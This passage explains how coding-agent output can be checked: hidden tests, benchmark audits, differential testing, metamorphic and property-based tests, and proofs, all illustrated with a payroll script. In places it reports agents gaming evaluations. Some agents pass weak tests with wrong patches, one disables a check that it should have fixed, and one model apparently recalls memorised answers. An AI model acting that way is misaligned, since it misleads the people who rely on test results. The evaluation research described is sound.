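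Tests with full coverage can also run code without checking what it does. Vera-Pérez and colleagues give the example of a list that counts its own changes. A test adds an item and confirms that the list now has one item. This runs the code that updates the counter, but the test doesn't check the counter, so it would still pass if someone deleted that code. To find such code, the researchers emptied one method (a named block of code) at a time, substituted a fixed result such as 0 or 1 where the program needed one, and reran the tests. They examined more than 28,000 methods in 21 open-source Java projects and found unchecked methods in every project. Developers from three of the projects then reviewed 101 of these methods and considered only 30 worth more testing. Much unchecked code evidently does little that its developers care about, but a clerk could not tell which code that was.

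### Wrong programs that pass

False passes were already common when models wrote only short functions. HumanEval, a popular set of 164 Python tasks, had fewer than ten tests per task on average. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) raised the average to 764, and GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. In one task, ChatGPT had to return the elements that two lists share, in order. Its code sorted them, then converted them to a set, a type that doesn't keep order. The code still passed the original tests because their outputs happened to come out in the right order.

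Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions. One was meant to check dates, but it rejected 31 December because it was missing a pair of brackets. None of the original tests revealed the error.

They also cut their large collection to between 11 and 14 tests per task, choosing the tests in different ways. Tests chosen to preserve branch coverage lowered GPT-4's score only to 86.0%, while tests chosen to catch the same mutants (programs with planted faults) lowered it to 82.9%. Tests that had caught wrong programs by other models lowered it to 78.7%, most of the way to the full collection's 76.2%. For several weaker models, coverage and mutants worked about equally well, but choosing tests by other models' failures again worked better. This supports the suspicion that planted faults differ from the mistakes models make. It also suggests that a clerk could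 learn more from a list of errors in past payroll scripts than from a coverage report.

On SWE-bench, a patch must fit into a large existing project. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, had a model write additional tests, checked the discrepancies by hand and found 36 tasks with too few tests. In one task, a plotting library had to handle missing data in either of two columns, but the original test only covered data missing from both at once. A patch that failed when only one column had missing data therefore passed.

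In total, they found 345 wrong patches that two versions of SWE-bench had counted as correct. Weak tests caused some of these errors, but a verdict can also be wrong when the test and its expected answer are right. SWE-bench reads its verdicts from a log, and the program that read the log misidentified tests whose entries ran over two lines. Correcting that program alone exposed 79 wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task version that OpenAI had asked engineers to screen. Wu and colleagues recall an older case in which a system for repairing the PHP interpreter, the program that runs PHP code, used the repaired interpreter to help judge whether it had passed its tests.

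SWE-bench also used to check patches only against the test files that developers had changed along with the original fix. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's tests on 877 patches from three agents that had passed this check, and 68 (7.8%) failed. One agent had written an encoder for a website's session data that was incompatible with the existing decoder, and a test in another file caught it.

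They then looked for inputs on which a patch and the developers' fix behaved differently, and found some for 29.6% of the patches. They examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 wrong and four right. They could not decide about the other 51 because the bug report did not say what should happen. From these results they estimated that 11% of all passing patches were wrong. One of the wrong patches was for a geometry library that reported imaginary coordinates where there were none. The agent switched off the check under the conditions in the bug report, which stopped the false reports but also let actual imaginary coordinates through.

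Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified and reran 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others. The first batch of new tests rejected at least one patch on 190 tasks. Adding tests that reached previously unexecuted code raised that number only to 198. The researchers then had a model write plausible wrong patches and tests to reject them, which raised it to 251.

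The 19.8% may include some correct patches. The researchers found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the developers' fix, and they revised those tests before the final count. Wu and colleagues point out that the count still depends on the assumptions in the revised tests. In one example, 25 patches failed because they could not handle a database password given as a number. The request, as the paper summarises it, did not mention numeric passwords, so reasonable people could disagree about whether those patches were wrong.

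The estimates also depend on how thoroughly researchers looked for false passes. The extra tests from Yu and colleagues' 2025 work rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, or about 1%. A low count of false passes may therefore mean either that the original tests are good or that the search for counterexamples was weak.

### Correct programs that fail

When a developer writes a test alongside a fix, the test may require details of the fix that were not in the request. A correct program that differs in those details will fail the test.

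In its first audit, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found material flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the 138, was narrow tests, which accept only one way of solving the problem. For example, one task was to make a diagram tool read type labels in Python code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the request, so a working solution that used any other name failed immediately. Another 18.8% had wide tests, which check for things nobody had asked for. In one case, the developers had fixed three bugs at once and the tests covered all three, but the agent received a description of only one.

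Wu and colleagues note that this sample cannot give a rate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed. It does give a minimum of 16%, since 82 of the 500 tasks would be flawed even if the other 362 had no flaws.

An agent can also pass a flawed test because it has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 completed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one, the tests required a setting called *edit_only*, and the model's written reasoning included the approximate version of the software that introduced it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set of longer tasks.

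OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports similar problems in the replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter marked 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents with a human supervisor reviewed these and judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while experienced software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Neither group reviewed the other 445 tasks, so the counts exclude any flaws there. Some of the broken tasks accept incomplete work rather than reject correct work. The engineers most often named such weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

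Overly strict tests take less work to find, because a reviewer only has to compare the request with the test. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) asked two AI models whether every reasonable correct solution would pass. In one flagged task, the request was only that a date field should not crash on an enormous year, but the test required the field to return exactly "0-0-0". Together, the models flagged 89% of the tasks known to be overly strict and 4% of those known to be sound. They then flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro.

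Aggarwal and Hu also had a model loosen the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified, and 61% of 2,186 previously failing patches then passed. Some of these patches may still be wrong, since loosening any test lets more patches through. When the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failing patches passed. The gap suggests that the flagged tests had rejected many correct patches, but 61% is an upper limit on the share of failing patches that were correct.

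The payroll clerk can avoid many of these false failures by testing only what appears on the payslip, because such a test doesn't depend on what the agent names its functions. The test can still be too narrow, for instance if it requires "$950.00" and the script prints "950". It can also be too wide if it covers holiday pay but the clerk forgot to mention holidays in the request. The clerk should therefore tell the agent every rule that the expected answers rely on. Otherwise the agent may change correct code to match a preference the clerk never stated.

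### What maintainers would accept

Hidden tests can also be compared with the judgment of the experts they stand in for. Four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Two worked on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The maintainers read each patch much as they normally would and either accepted it or asked for changes. They knew that patches had passed automated tests, but not whether a person or a model had written them.

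Maintainers don't always agree with earlier decisions, so they also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted, and approved 68% of them. The analysis treats 68% as the highest rate any model could be expected to achieve and divides each model's approval rate by it. For example, if the maintainers would accept a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%.

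After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Even allowing for their inconsistency, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so these differences may reflect the reviewers as much as the projects.

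The maintainers rejected passing patches for three main reasons. Some did not solve the reported problem or contained bugs, some broke other code, and some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches also failed at their main task. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality, and GPT-5 was weaker than the Claude models in that respect.

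Only the first two reasons concern what the program does. Poor code quality can make a script harder to change later, but a clerk might never notice it if the script pays everyone correctly. The 24.2 points therefore measure everything that expert review adds to these tests, including some things that no comparison of outputs could detect, and should not be read as a rate of false passes.

The comparison has other limits. Each model had one attempt and couldn't respond to the maintainers' feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. Better instructions might prevent many of the complaints about style, so the gap doesn't show that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The newest model tested dates from late 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use, and may have recognised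 some of the old human fixes.

### Why the maintainers found few false failures

The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. They found a valid patch for only one task (3.7%). In the same benchmark, OpenAI's engineers found flaws in 59.4% of the tasks they audited.

Most of the difference probably comes from how the two groups got their samples. The maintainers saw a few failures from a pilot and a later check, and an ordinary failure is often just a wrong patch. OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model had failed repeatedly, where an unfair test is most likely. Aggarwal and Hu's judges likewise flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 leading submissions solved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of the submissions solved.

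The two groups also asked different questions. OpenAI's engineers asked whether a task's tests could reject a correct solution, while the maintainers asked whether they would accept a particular patch. The maintainers would not have counted a working but badly written patch as a false failure. Their 27 tasks are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if the tasks had been a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

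A single failure on one of the clerk's tests is more likely to mean a mistake in the script than in the test. If a capable agent keeps failing the same test, the clerk should work out the expected pay again by hand and check that the request states every rule used to calculate it.

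## Comparing the output with another program's

The clerk can work out the expected pay by hand for only a few dozen tests. If another program already does the same job, the clerk can run both on thousands of timesheets and check only the ones where their outputs differ. Testers call this differential testing. Barr and colleagues credit the idea to Davis and Weyuker, who called the second program a pseudo-oracle and wanted it written by a different team or in a different language.

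Two programs that are meant to follow the same rules should give the same output for the same valid input, so if they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The disagreement doesn't show which one, but with three or more programs, a tester can guess by majority vote.

The input does have to be valid. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, reported more than 325 bugs found by differential testing. Their tool, Csmith, generated random programs in C, a language whose standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined, such as adding past the largest whole number the computer can store. A compiler may do anything with a program that has undefined behaviour, so two correct compilers can disagree about it. Most of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding such programs. The payroll equivalent is a timesheet with a 26-hour day. One script might pay for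 26 hours and another reject the timesheet, and the overtime rule doesn't settle which is right.

Inputs that the task doesn't allow can cause most of the disagreements. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, had models write test inputs for programming-contest problems and took the expected output from one program that the contest had accepted. Measured against that output, evolving the tests with feedback seemed to catch 11 to 13 percentage points more wrong programs than generating them in a single attempt. The researchers then removed every test on which another accepted program crashed or disagreed, and the gain fell to between −1.5 and 2.2 points. Two doctoral students reviewed 300 of the disputed inputs and jointly concluded that about 94% of disputed inputs broke the rules of the problem and about 4% were valid.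 So someone who knows which inputs the task allows has to check a disagreement before anyone changes the code.

### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose two programs each give a wrong output on 10% of inputs. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of inputs. More generally, if *p* is the error rate of each program and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors (0 if they are independent, 1 if the programs always fail together), then:

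P(both wrong) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 85.5% |
| One right, one wrong | 18% | 9% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 5.5% |

The correlated programs are no more accurate than the independent ones, but they seem more reliable because they give the clerk about half as many disagreements to check. If their wrong outputs always matched, 6.0% of the outputs they agreed on would be wrong, compared with 1.2% for the independent programs.

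Comparing two wrong programs misses the fault only when their outputs match. For days of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 5 hours, the correct pay is $950. The script that applies the overtime rate to the whole week pays $1,350, and the one that counts overtime by the day pays $980, so the clerk would see a disagreement. Two scripts that both count overtime by the day would agree on $980. Programs that share a misreading usually produce the same wrong amount. Unrelated mistakes seldom do, but if the output is only yes or no, two wrong answers always match because only one wrong answer is possible.

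The accuracy of the reference program also limits how many mistakes the comparison can miss. Two programs can't both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong. If the firm's old payroll package is wrong on 0.1% of timesheets, the comparison can miss a mistake on at most 0.1% of timesheets, however strongly the two programs' errors are correlated.

### Separately written programs

In the 1980s, engineers were using pairs of separately written programs in aircraft and railway signalling. Some argued that testers could accept any output on which two such programs agreed, because the programs were unlikely to contain the same fault. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether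 to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

Individually, the versions were very good, with six never failing and the worst giving the right answer on 99% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures at the same rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight versions failed together. Students at one university often made the same mistakes as students at the other.

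About half of the faults involved more than one version. For example, the program had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. If they do, the other two points seen from any one of them are either in the same direction (0 degrees) or in opposite directions (180 degrees). More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

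Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone. They also suggest that compilers and tests may remove individual slips more easily than common misconceptions, so the faults that remain are the shared ones. If so, coding agents may have the same problem, because they run and repair their code before anyone compares it with another program.

The experiment covered one problem and programs of at most 1,004 lines, but Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated it with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the same specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed 200 acceptance tests. Across a million inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. The other 21 often failed on the same inputs. Two or more programs were wrong on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent.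 One very faulty program accounts for most of the expected 115. Among the 17 programs written in Rust, two or more were wrong on 419 inputs, compared with 5 expected.

Comparing with a program from a different agent often didn't help. In 87 of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agents, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The main cause was a mistake in geometry. The specification requires checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many programs calculated the circle through all three points. When the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them.

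Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. It helped most with isolated mistakes. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed 419 times. Voting could not remove the geometry mistake when two of the three programs shared it. None of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed, so a comparison with any of them would have exposed the mistake.

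### An established compiler as the reference

The best reference is usually an established program that other people wrote and tested before the agent started. Mughal and Bilal also rank a separately developed reference above agreement among programs from a single model, because a more independent reference makes the comparison a stronger check.

C compilers are a favourable case. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output. They contrast this with Knight and Leveson's result and suggest that compilers differ in how they represent a program internally, where most of the bugs occur. It probably also helps that each test program prints a checksum, a number calculated from its final data, because two different errors would rarely produce the same checksum.

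In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes an experiment in which 16 agents wrote a C compiler. The agents worked for two weeks, at a cost of nearly $20,000, and produced 100,000 lines of Rust. The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the established test suites he tried, and it could build the Linux kernel.

The kernel was hard to use as a test because one fault could stop it from working, and every agent then tried to fix that same fault. Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. His test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the selected files were probably fine. If it didn't, the test program could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again until it had narrowed down the fault. Different agents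 could then work on faults in different files. Some faults appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, and these needed a further search.

The comparison located faults without anyone writing down what each file should compile to. The resulting compiler was not a complete replacement for GCC. It still relied on GCC for an early stage of booting Linux on ordinary PCs, because its own code for that stage was over 60 kilobytes and the limit was 32. It also failed to build some projects, and the programs it produced ran slower than those GCC produced with all optimisations switched off.

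The checks took a lot of expert work, even though no person wrote the compiler's code. Carlini says most of his effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He looked for good test suites, wrote scripts to build and check real software, watched for recurring mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. He also added automatic checks when new features kept breaking old ones.

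The compiler also had basic faults despite its 99% pass rate. Results posted on GitHub showed that it silently mistranslated 14 of 101 random programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen, a similar tool. Regehr (2026), whose research group built both tools, wanted to see how far the compiler was from being correct. Each time YARPGen exposed a mistranslation, he used another tool to shrink the test program to a few lines, then gave it to a Codex agent along with GCC and another established compiler for comparison. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 further tests with each tool found no further faults.

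Zero failures in 200,000 tests suggests a failure rate below about 1.5 in 100,000 for the kind of programs each tool generates. Csmith doesn't generate programs that handle text or do decimal arithmetic, so its tests provide little evidence about those. Regehr expects that more bugs remain in the kinds of programs the tools don't generate.

Regehr doesn't know Rust and didn't try to understand the compiler's code, so in that narrow sense execution feedback did replace reading it. But his years of testing compilers mattered. Once, the shrunken test program contained undefined behaviour, so it couldn't establish that the compiler had a fault, and the agent went badly wrong trying to fix one. Regehr noticed and discarded the change, which a user without his experience might have kept.

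### A public test suite

Some public standards come with a conformance suite, a collection of inputs and the outputs that any program following the standard should produce. The suite can be a better reference than an existing program, because people can inspect and correct each expected output.

Emil Stenström had agents build JustHTML, a program that works out the structure of a web page even when the page's code is broken. The public suite for this task contains thousands of tests. According to his account on Friendly Bit, *How I wrote JustHTML using coding agents*, the first version passed fewer than 1% of them and a later one passed all. An older program called html5lib, regarded as the reference implementation, passed 88%. If Stenström had relied on html5lib alone, the agents might have copied its mistakes.

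Stenström writes that he still doesn't "properly" know HTML5, the standard the program follows. An agent once wrote 690 lines of Rust that passed the tests, though he couldn't read them. But he is a programmer who spent a couple of months of spare time on the project, reviewed the changes and corrected design decisions he disliked. His account doesn't show what someone without those skills would have achieved.

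A perfect score also encouraged Stenström to take a risk. He reasoned that the suite covered everything important, so he had the agent delete code that no test executed, and one component shrank from 786 lines to 453. He then worried that he had removed too much. A fuzzer that the agent wrote did crash the program, but after repairs the program processed 3 million generated pages without crashing. Checking whether it also interpreted those pages correctly would require comparing its output with another program's.

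Once a test suite exists, further versions of a program take little work. Willison (2025) describes in *I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2* how an agent translated the program in four and a half hours from two initial prompts and a few small follow-ups. The translation passed 9,200 of the suite's tests. Most of the expert work had gone into the standard and the suite years earlier.

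Such translations are poor references for each other. Stenström's final version borrowed its logic from an established Rust program, and Willison's agent started from Stenström's version. If all three agree about a page that the suite doesn't cover, they may share a mistake that came from the Rust program.

### The previous version

The previous version of a program is even less independent, because the new one often starts as a copy of it. Comparing the two is most useful when the program's behaviour should not change. In February 2026, the Ladybird web browser project replaced part of its JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages, with a Rust translation of the C++ code. AI agents did the translation, though Ladybird (2026) describes the work as "human-directed rather than autonomous".

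The new code's output had to match the old code's byte for byte. Kling (2026) reports that the translation was about 25,000 lines and took two weeks, and that none of 65,359 tests gave a worse result than before. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running side by side, comparing them on every page. This is strong evidence that the translation was faithful. The check could not catch mistakes copied from the C++ version, but that was acceptable for this project because correcting them was a separate job.

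When the rules change, the old program remains a useful reference only where the change has no effect. Barr and colleagues formally define a new oracle that uses the new rule for the inputs it covers and the old oracle for everything else. To check a script that adds double pay on public holidays, the clerk can run a year of timesheets through both the old and new scripts. Any difference in a week without a holiday is a mistake or an unrequested change. In a week with a holiday, the pay should differ, but the clerk has to work out the correct amount without the old script, and decide how double pay combines with overtime if the firm's rule doesn't cover this.

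### Several programs from one model

If there is no older program, the clerk can ask a model to write the script several times and compare the results. Like Mehta's repeated runs of GPT-5, this can expose mistakes that vary between attempts, but not a misreading repeated in all of them.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how independently such programs fail. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five languages. On ordinary inputs, 66% of program pairs failed on the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict. On extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted numbers, the share rose to 72%.

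The researchers then let groups of five programs vote, and compared the improvement with what they would have seen if the programs had failed independently. Groups from more than one model achieved 44% of that improvement, and groups from a single model achieved 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when the new prompt asked for an unconventional solution. A clerk therefore gains little by telling the same model to try a different approach.

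Using a second model improves the comparison but not necessarily the script. The single-model groups were right slightly more often than the mixed ones (0.94 versus 0.91 on the study's measure of reliability), probably because the strong models supplied more of the programs that passed the initial screening. Most of the 12 models were small or old, and the researchers excluded problems that were very easy or very hard for them, so these figures don't apply to a current agent writing a payroll script.

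When one model writes several scripts, none is more authoritative than the others. If four calculate $860 for the uneven week and one calculates $800, a majority vote would choose the wrong rule. But the disagreement shows the clerk which timesheet to check, and the clerk can settle it from the overtime rule without reading any code. For a non-expert, the disagreements are probably more useful than the vote. Having a model choose between the scripts would bring back the same uncertainty, because that model may also misread the rule.

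### Checking payroll against past pay slips

The payroll clerk already has a good reference, because the firm kept its timesheets and pay slips from before the agent was involved. The clerk can run the new script on last year's timesheets and list every employee and week for which the two amounts differ. Each of the three wrong-pay mistakes will appear on the list if the timesheets include the right kind of week:

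| Mistake | Week that exposes it | Pay slip | New script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-week overtime | Any week above 40 hours, such as five 9-hour days | $950 | $1,350 |
| Daily overtime | One with a day above 8 hours and another below, such as 10, 10, 10, 5 and 5 hours | $800 | $860 |
| Skipped rows | One with an unreadable entry, such as "9h" for one of five 9-hour days | $950 | $720 |

Unlike a handwritten test, the comparison doesn't require the clerk to have thought of daily overtime beforehand, because an ordinary year of timesheets will probably contain many uneven weeks. Badly typed entries are rarer, so a short comparison could miss them. If one timesheet in 100 has one, a firm with 30 employees has about a 70% chance of finding at least one in four weeks (1 − 0.99¹²⁰). Over a full year it is almost certain to find one, and running the script on 52 weeks takes little more effort than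 running it on four.

The timesheets must be the originals. If someone corrected "9h" to "9" before last year's payroll run and saved only the corrected copy, the comparison won't test how the script handles "9h". The script must also use the hourly rate that applied at the time, or every pay slip from before a raise will differ.

Some differences will be harmless, such as a bonus or a correction made by hand. Others may be mistakes in last year's payroll. If the old system also counted overtime by the day, a script that does the same will pass the comparison, so the clerk should still calculate pay for a few uneven weeks from the written rule. The list of differences also won't reveal the exposed file.

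## Properties and proofs

A clerk with no old pay slips can still test the script by checking statements that hold for every week, whatever the correct pay is. Testers call such a statement a property. Under a weekly overtime rule, for instance, pay depends only on the total hours, so moving an hour from Monday to Tuesday must not change the pay. The clerk can't use this property to work out what any employee should earn, but a computer can check it on thousands of weeks, far more than anyone could work out by hand.

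### Relations between runs

A metamorphic relation is a property that connects the outputs of two or more runs of a program. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) uses the sine function as its main example. Because sin x = sin(π − x) for every x, a tester who doesn't know the value of sin 12 can still run the program on 12 and on π − 12 and check that the results match, allowing for rounding. A program that calculated the cosine by mistake would fail, because it would return about 0.84 for 12 and −0.84 for π − 12. A program that always returned zero would pass, so passing the check doesn't show that a program is correct.

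For the payroll script, the clerk can start from five 9-hour days and move hours from Tuesday to Monday:

| Hours | Correct script | Daily overtime | Whole-week overtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | $950 | $950 | $1,350 |
| 10, 8, 9, 9, 9 | $950 | $950 | $1,350 |
| 13, 5, 9, 9, 9 | $950 | $980 | $1,350 |

Moving four hours exposes the daily overtime mistake because Tuesday drops to 5 hours, but moving one hour doesn't, because no day drops below 8. The survey reports several studies in which relations caught more faults when the second run differed more from the first, as in this example.

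The whole-week mistake passes both times because the total is always 45 hours. A second relation requires one extra hour of work to add either $20 or $30 to the week's pay. The faulty script fails this check because it raises pay from $800 at 40 hours to $1,230 at 41. A script that ignores overtime and pays $20 for every hour would still satisfy both relations. To rule that out, the clerk needs at least one expected answer, such as $950 for 45 hours.

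Segura and colleagues reviewed 119 papers from 1998 to 2015 and counted about 295 real faults that metamorphic testing had found in 36 tools. Some of the most productive work was on compilers. Researchers ran a program on some inputs, deleted the code that never ran on those inputs, and compiled the program again. The new version should behave the same on those inputs, so any difference indicated a compiler fault. This method found 147 confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM without a second compiler for comparison.

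In another experiment that the survey describes, students wrote relations for five programs. Three to six varied relations caught faults about as well as checking the outputs against the expected ones. Five programs are too few to settle how many relations a tester needs, but the clerk may not need many.

People usually write relations by hand, which according to the survey takes thorough knowledge of the program. The studies it covers disagree about what kind of knowledge matters. One concluded that understanding the problem isn't enough to choose good relations, and that the tester should also look at the algorithm. Another, on programs that calculate matrix determinants, found that good relations usually came from the meaning of the calculation. The payroll relations come from the overtime rule alone, so the clerk could have written them, but would also have had to move more than one hour.

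### Searching for a counterexample

In property-based testing, a tool chooses the test inputs. Someone writes a property that the program should satisfy and a generator that describes the inputs to try. The tool then runs the program on generated inputs and looks for one that breaks the property. QuickCheck introduced the method for Haskell in 2000, and Hypothesis is a popular version for Python. When such a tool finds a counterexample, it also looks for a simpler input that still fails, a step called shrinking.

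With the daily overtime script, the tool might find a messy week and then reduce it to a single 9-hour day and no other work. The script pays $190 for that week, but only $180 if one of the nine hours moves to another day. A clerk who sees those two figures can recognise that the script calculates overtime by the day, even without having thought of such a rule beforehand.

A second property is that the hours paid equal the hours entered. Checking it should reveal that the script skips rows and pays for only 36 of 45 hours, but a careless test would miss this. A generator that produces only clean numbers never triggers the fault. If the test reads the timesheet with the script's own code, it counts 36 hours on both sides and passes. The generator should choose the hours first, say five entries of 9, and then write one as "9h", so that the test has its own record of the 45 hours. The property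 must also allow the script to stop and name the bad row, since the clerk asked for that.

Some faults appear only with rare inputs. If employees work whole hours, the extra-hour relation catches the whole-week overtime mistake only when the first week has exactly 40 hours. A generator that picks a random number of hours from 0 to 12 for each of the five days produces such a week about 2.4% of the time. Twenty random weeks would have a 39% chance of exposing the mistake, and 200 weeks would have a 99% chance. The faults in experiments were often easier to trigger. Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, found that 76% of the planted faults that tests caught turned up within the first 20 inputs. Extra runs take almost no time for a small script, so the clerk can ask for thousands.

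### Properties proposed by models

Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) note in *Agentic Property-Based Testing* that property-based testing is less popular than testing with examples because meaningful properties are hard to find. They built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that reads a program and its documentation, proposes properties, tests them and reports violations. It wrote 984 bug reports on 100 popular Python packages. After a model screened out the lowest-scoring fifth of the reports, two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 50 and judged 56% valid and 32% worth sending to the developers.

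One valid report concerned a function in NumPy, a library for numerical work. The function should have returned only non-negative random numbers but sometimes returned negative ones, and the maintainers accepted a fix. Another report relied on the property that Easter falls on a Sunday. A date library returned other weekdays for some years, but its maintainers replied that this was intended because the dates followed the older Julian calendar. The agent had no way to tell an intended exception from a bug. The reviewers also struggled, and their agreement was weak before they discussed the reports (a kappa of 0.31).

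Newer models are good at finding violations when the documentation describes the intended behaviour. For *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 365 bugs in Python libraries, choosing bugs that ordinary random inputs would almost never trigger. Models told to write property-based tests found between 42% and 83% of them. Without that instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 tended to stop after exposing a single bug, so it helps to ask for properties explicitly. When Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) later ran Claude Opus 5 on the same problems for *Spec-Driven PBT*, it found 88% of the bugs.

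Shukla and colleagues mainly asked whether properties should come from the request or from the code. They used 25 applications that coding agents had built from written requirements. One testing agent wrote its first properties from the requirements before it opened the code, and another saw only the code. Together they found 169 candidate bugs. Both agents found 70 of these, only the first found 56, and only the second found 43.

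The requirements for a photo-sharing application said that following a public account takes effect immediately. The first agent tested this for pairs of users with six different histories, and one history failed. A follow request made while the account was private stayed pending after the account became public. The bugs that only the second agent found more often involved malformed input, such as a quantity that crashed a shopping cart.

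A chat application shows the danger of relying on the code alone. The requirements let a member with the right permission remove another member of equal rank. The server allowed this, but the code that controlled the "remove" button did not. Both agents found the contradiction, but the one that had seen only the code proposed changing the server, which already met the requirements.

These counts are approximate, because a model was used to classify which failures were real bugs. People checked 25 of the candidates and agreed with the classification each time. The agents also had different instructions, so the source of the properties may not explain all the difference. In a separate comparison with closely matched instructions, properties from the requirements alone exposed fewer candidate bugs than properties from the code alone, which is a good reason to use both.

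For payroll, the code is a poor source of properties. An agent that reads the daily overtime script could propose that overtime equals the hours above 8 on each day, and the script would pass on every generated week, whether or not it follows the firm's rule. The clerk should ask where each property came from and reject any that the agent cannot trace to that rule.

### Proving a property for every input

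A property can hold on ten thousand generated inputs and fail on the next. Formal verification replaces the sample with a proof that covers every permitted input. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "vericoding" for a model writing both code and a proof that the code meets a given formal specification. A separate program, the checker, accepts or rejects the proof.

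A specification usually has preconditions, which the input must meet, and postconditions, which the output must then meet. Suppose part of the payroll script adds up a week's hours:

- Precondition: every entry is a number from 0 to 24.
- Postcondition: the total equals the sum of all the entries.

The script reads one entry at a time, and a proof can't go through every possible timesheet. It uses a loop invariant, a statement that stays true as the loop runs. Here the invariant is that the running total equals the sum of the entries read so far. The proof has to establish three facts:

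1. The invariant holds before the first entry, because the total is zero and the script has read nothing.
2. If it holds before an entry, it still holds after the script has added that entry.
3. After the last entry, it implies the postcondition.

If the script skipped every entry above 12, the second step would fail and the checker would reject the proof. But if it skips only entries that aren't numbers, such as "9h", the proof succeeds, because the precondition excludes those entries. The theorem is true, but the script still pays $720 instead of $950 when someone types "9h".

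Verification tools differ in how much of the proof someone has to write. Dafny and Verus use an automatic solver for most steps but still need hints, such as invariants. Lean needs a more explicit proof and checks each step with a core program called its kernel.

### Valid proofs of useless programs

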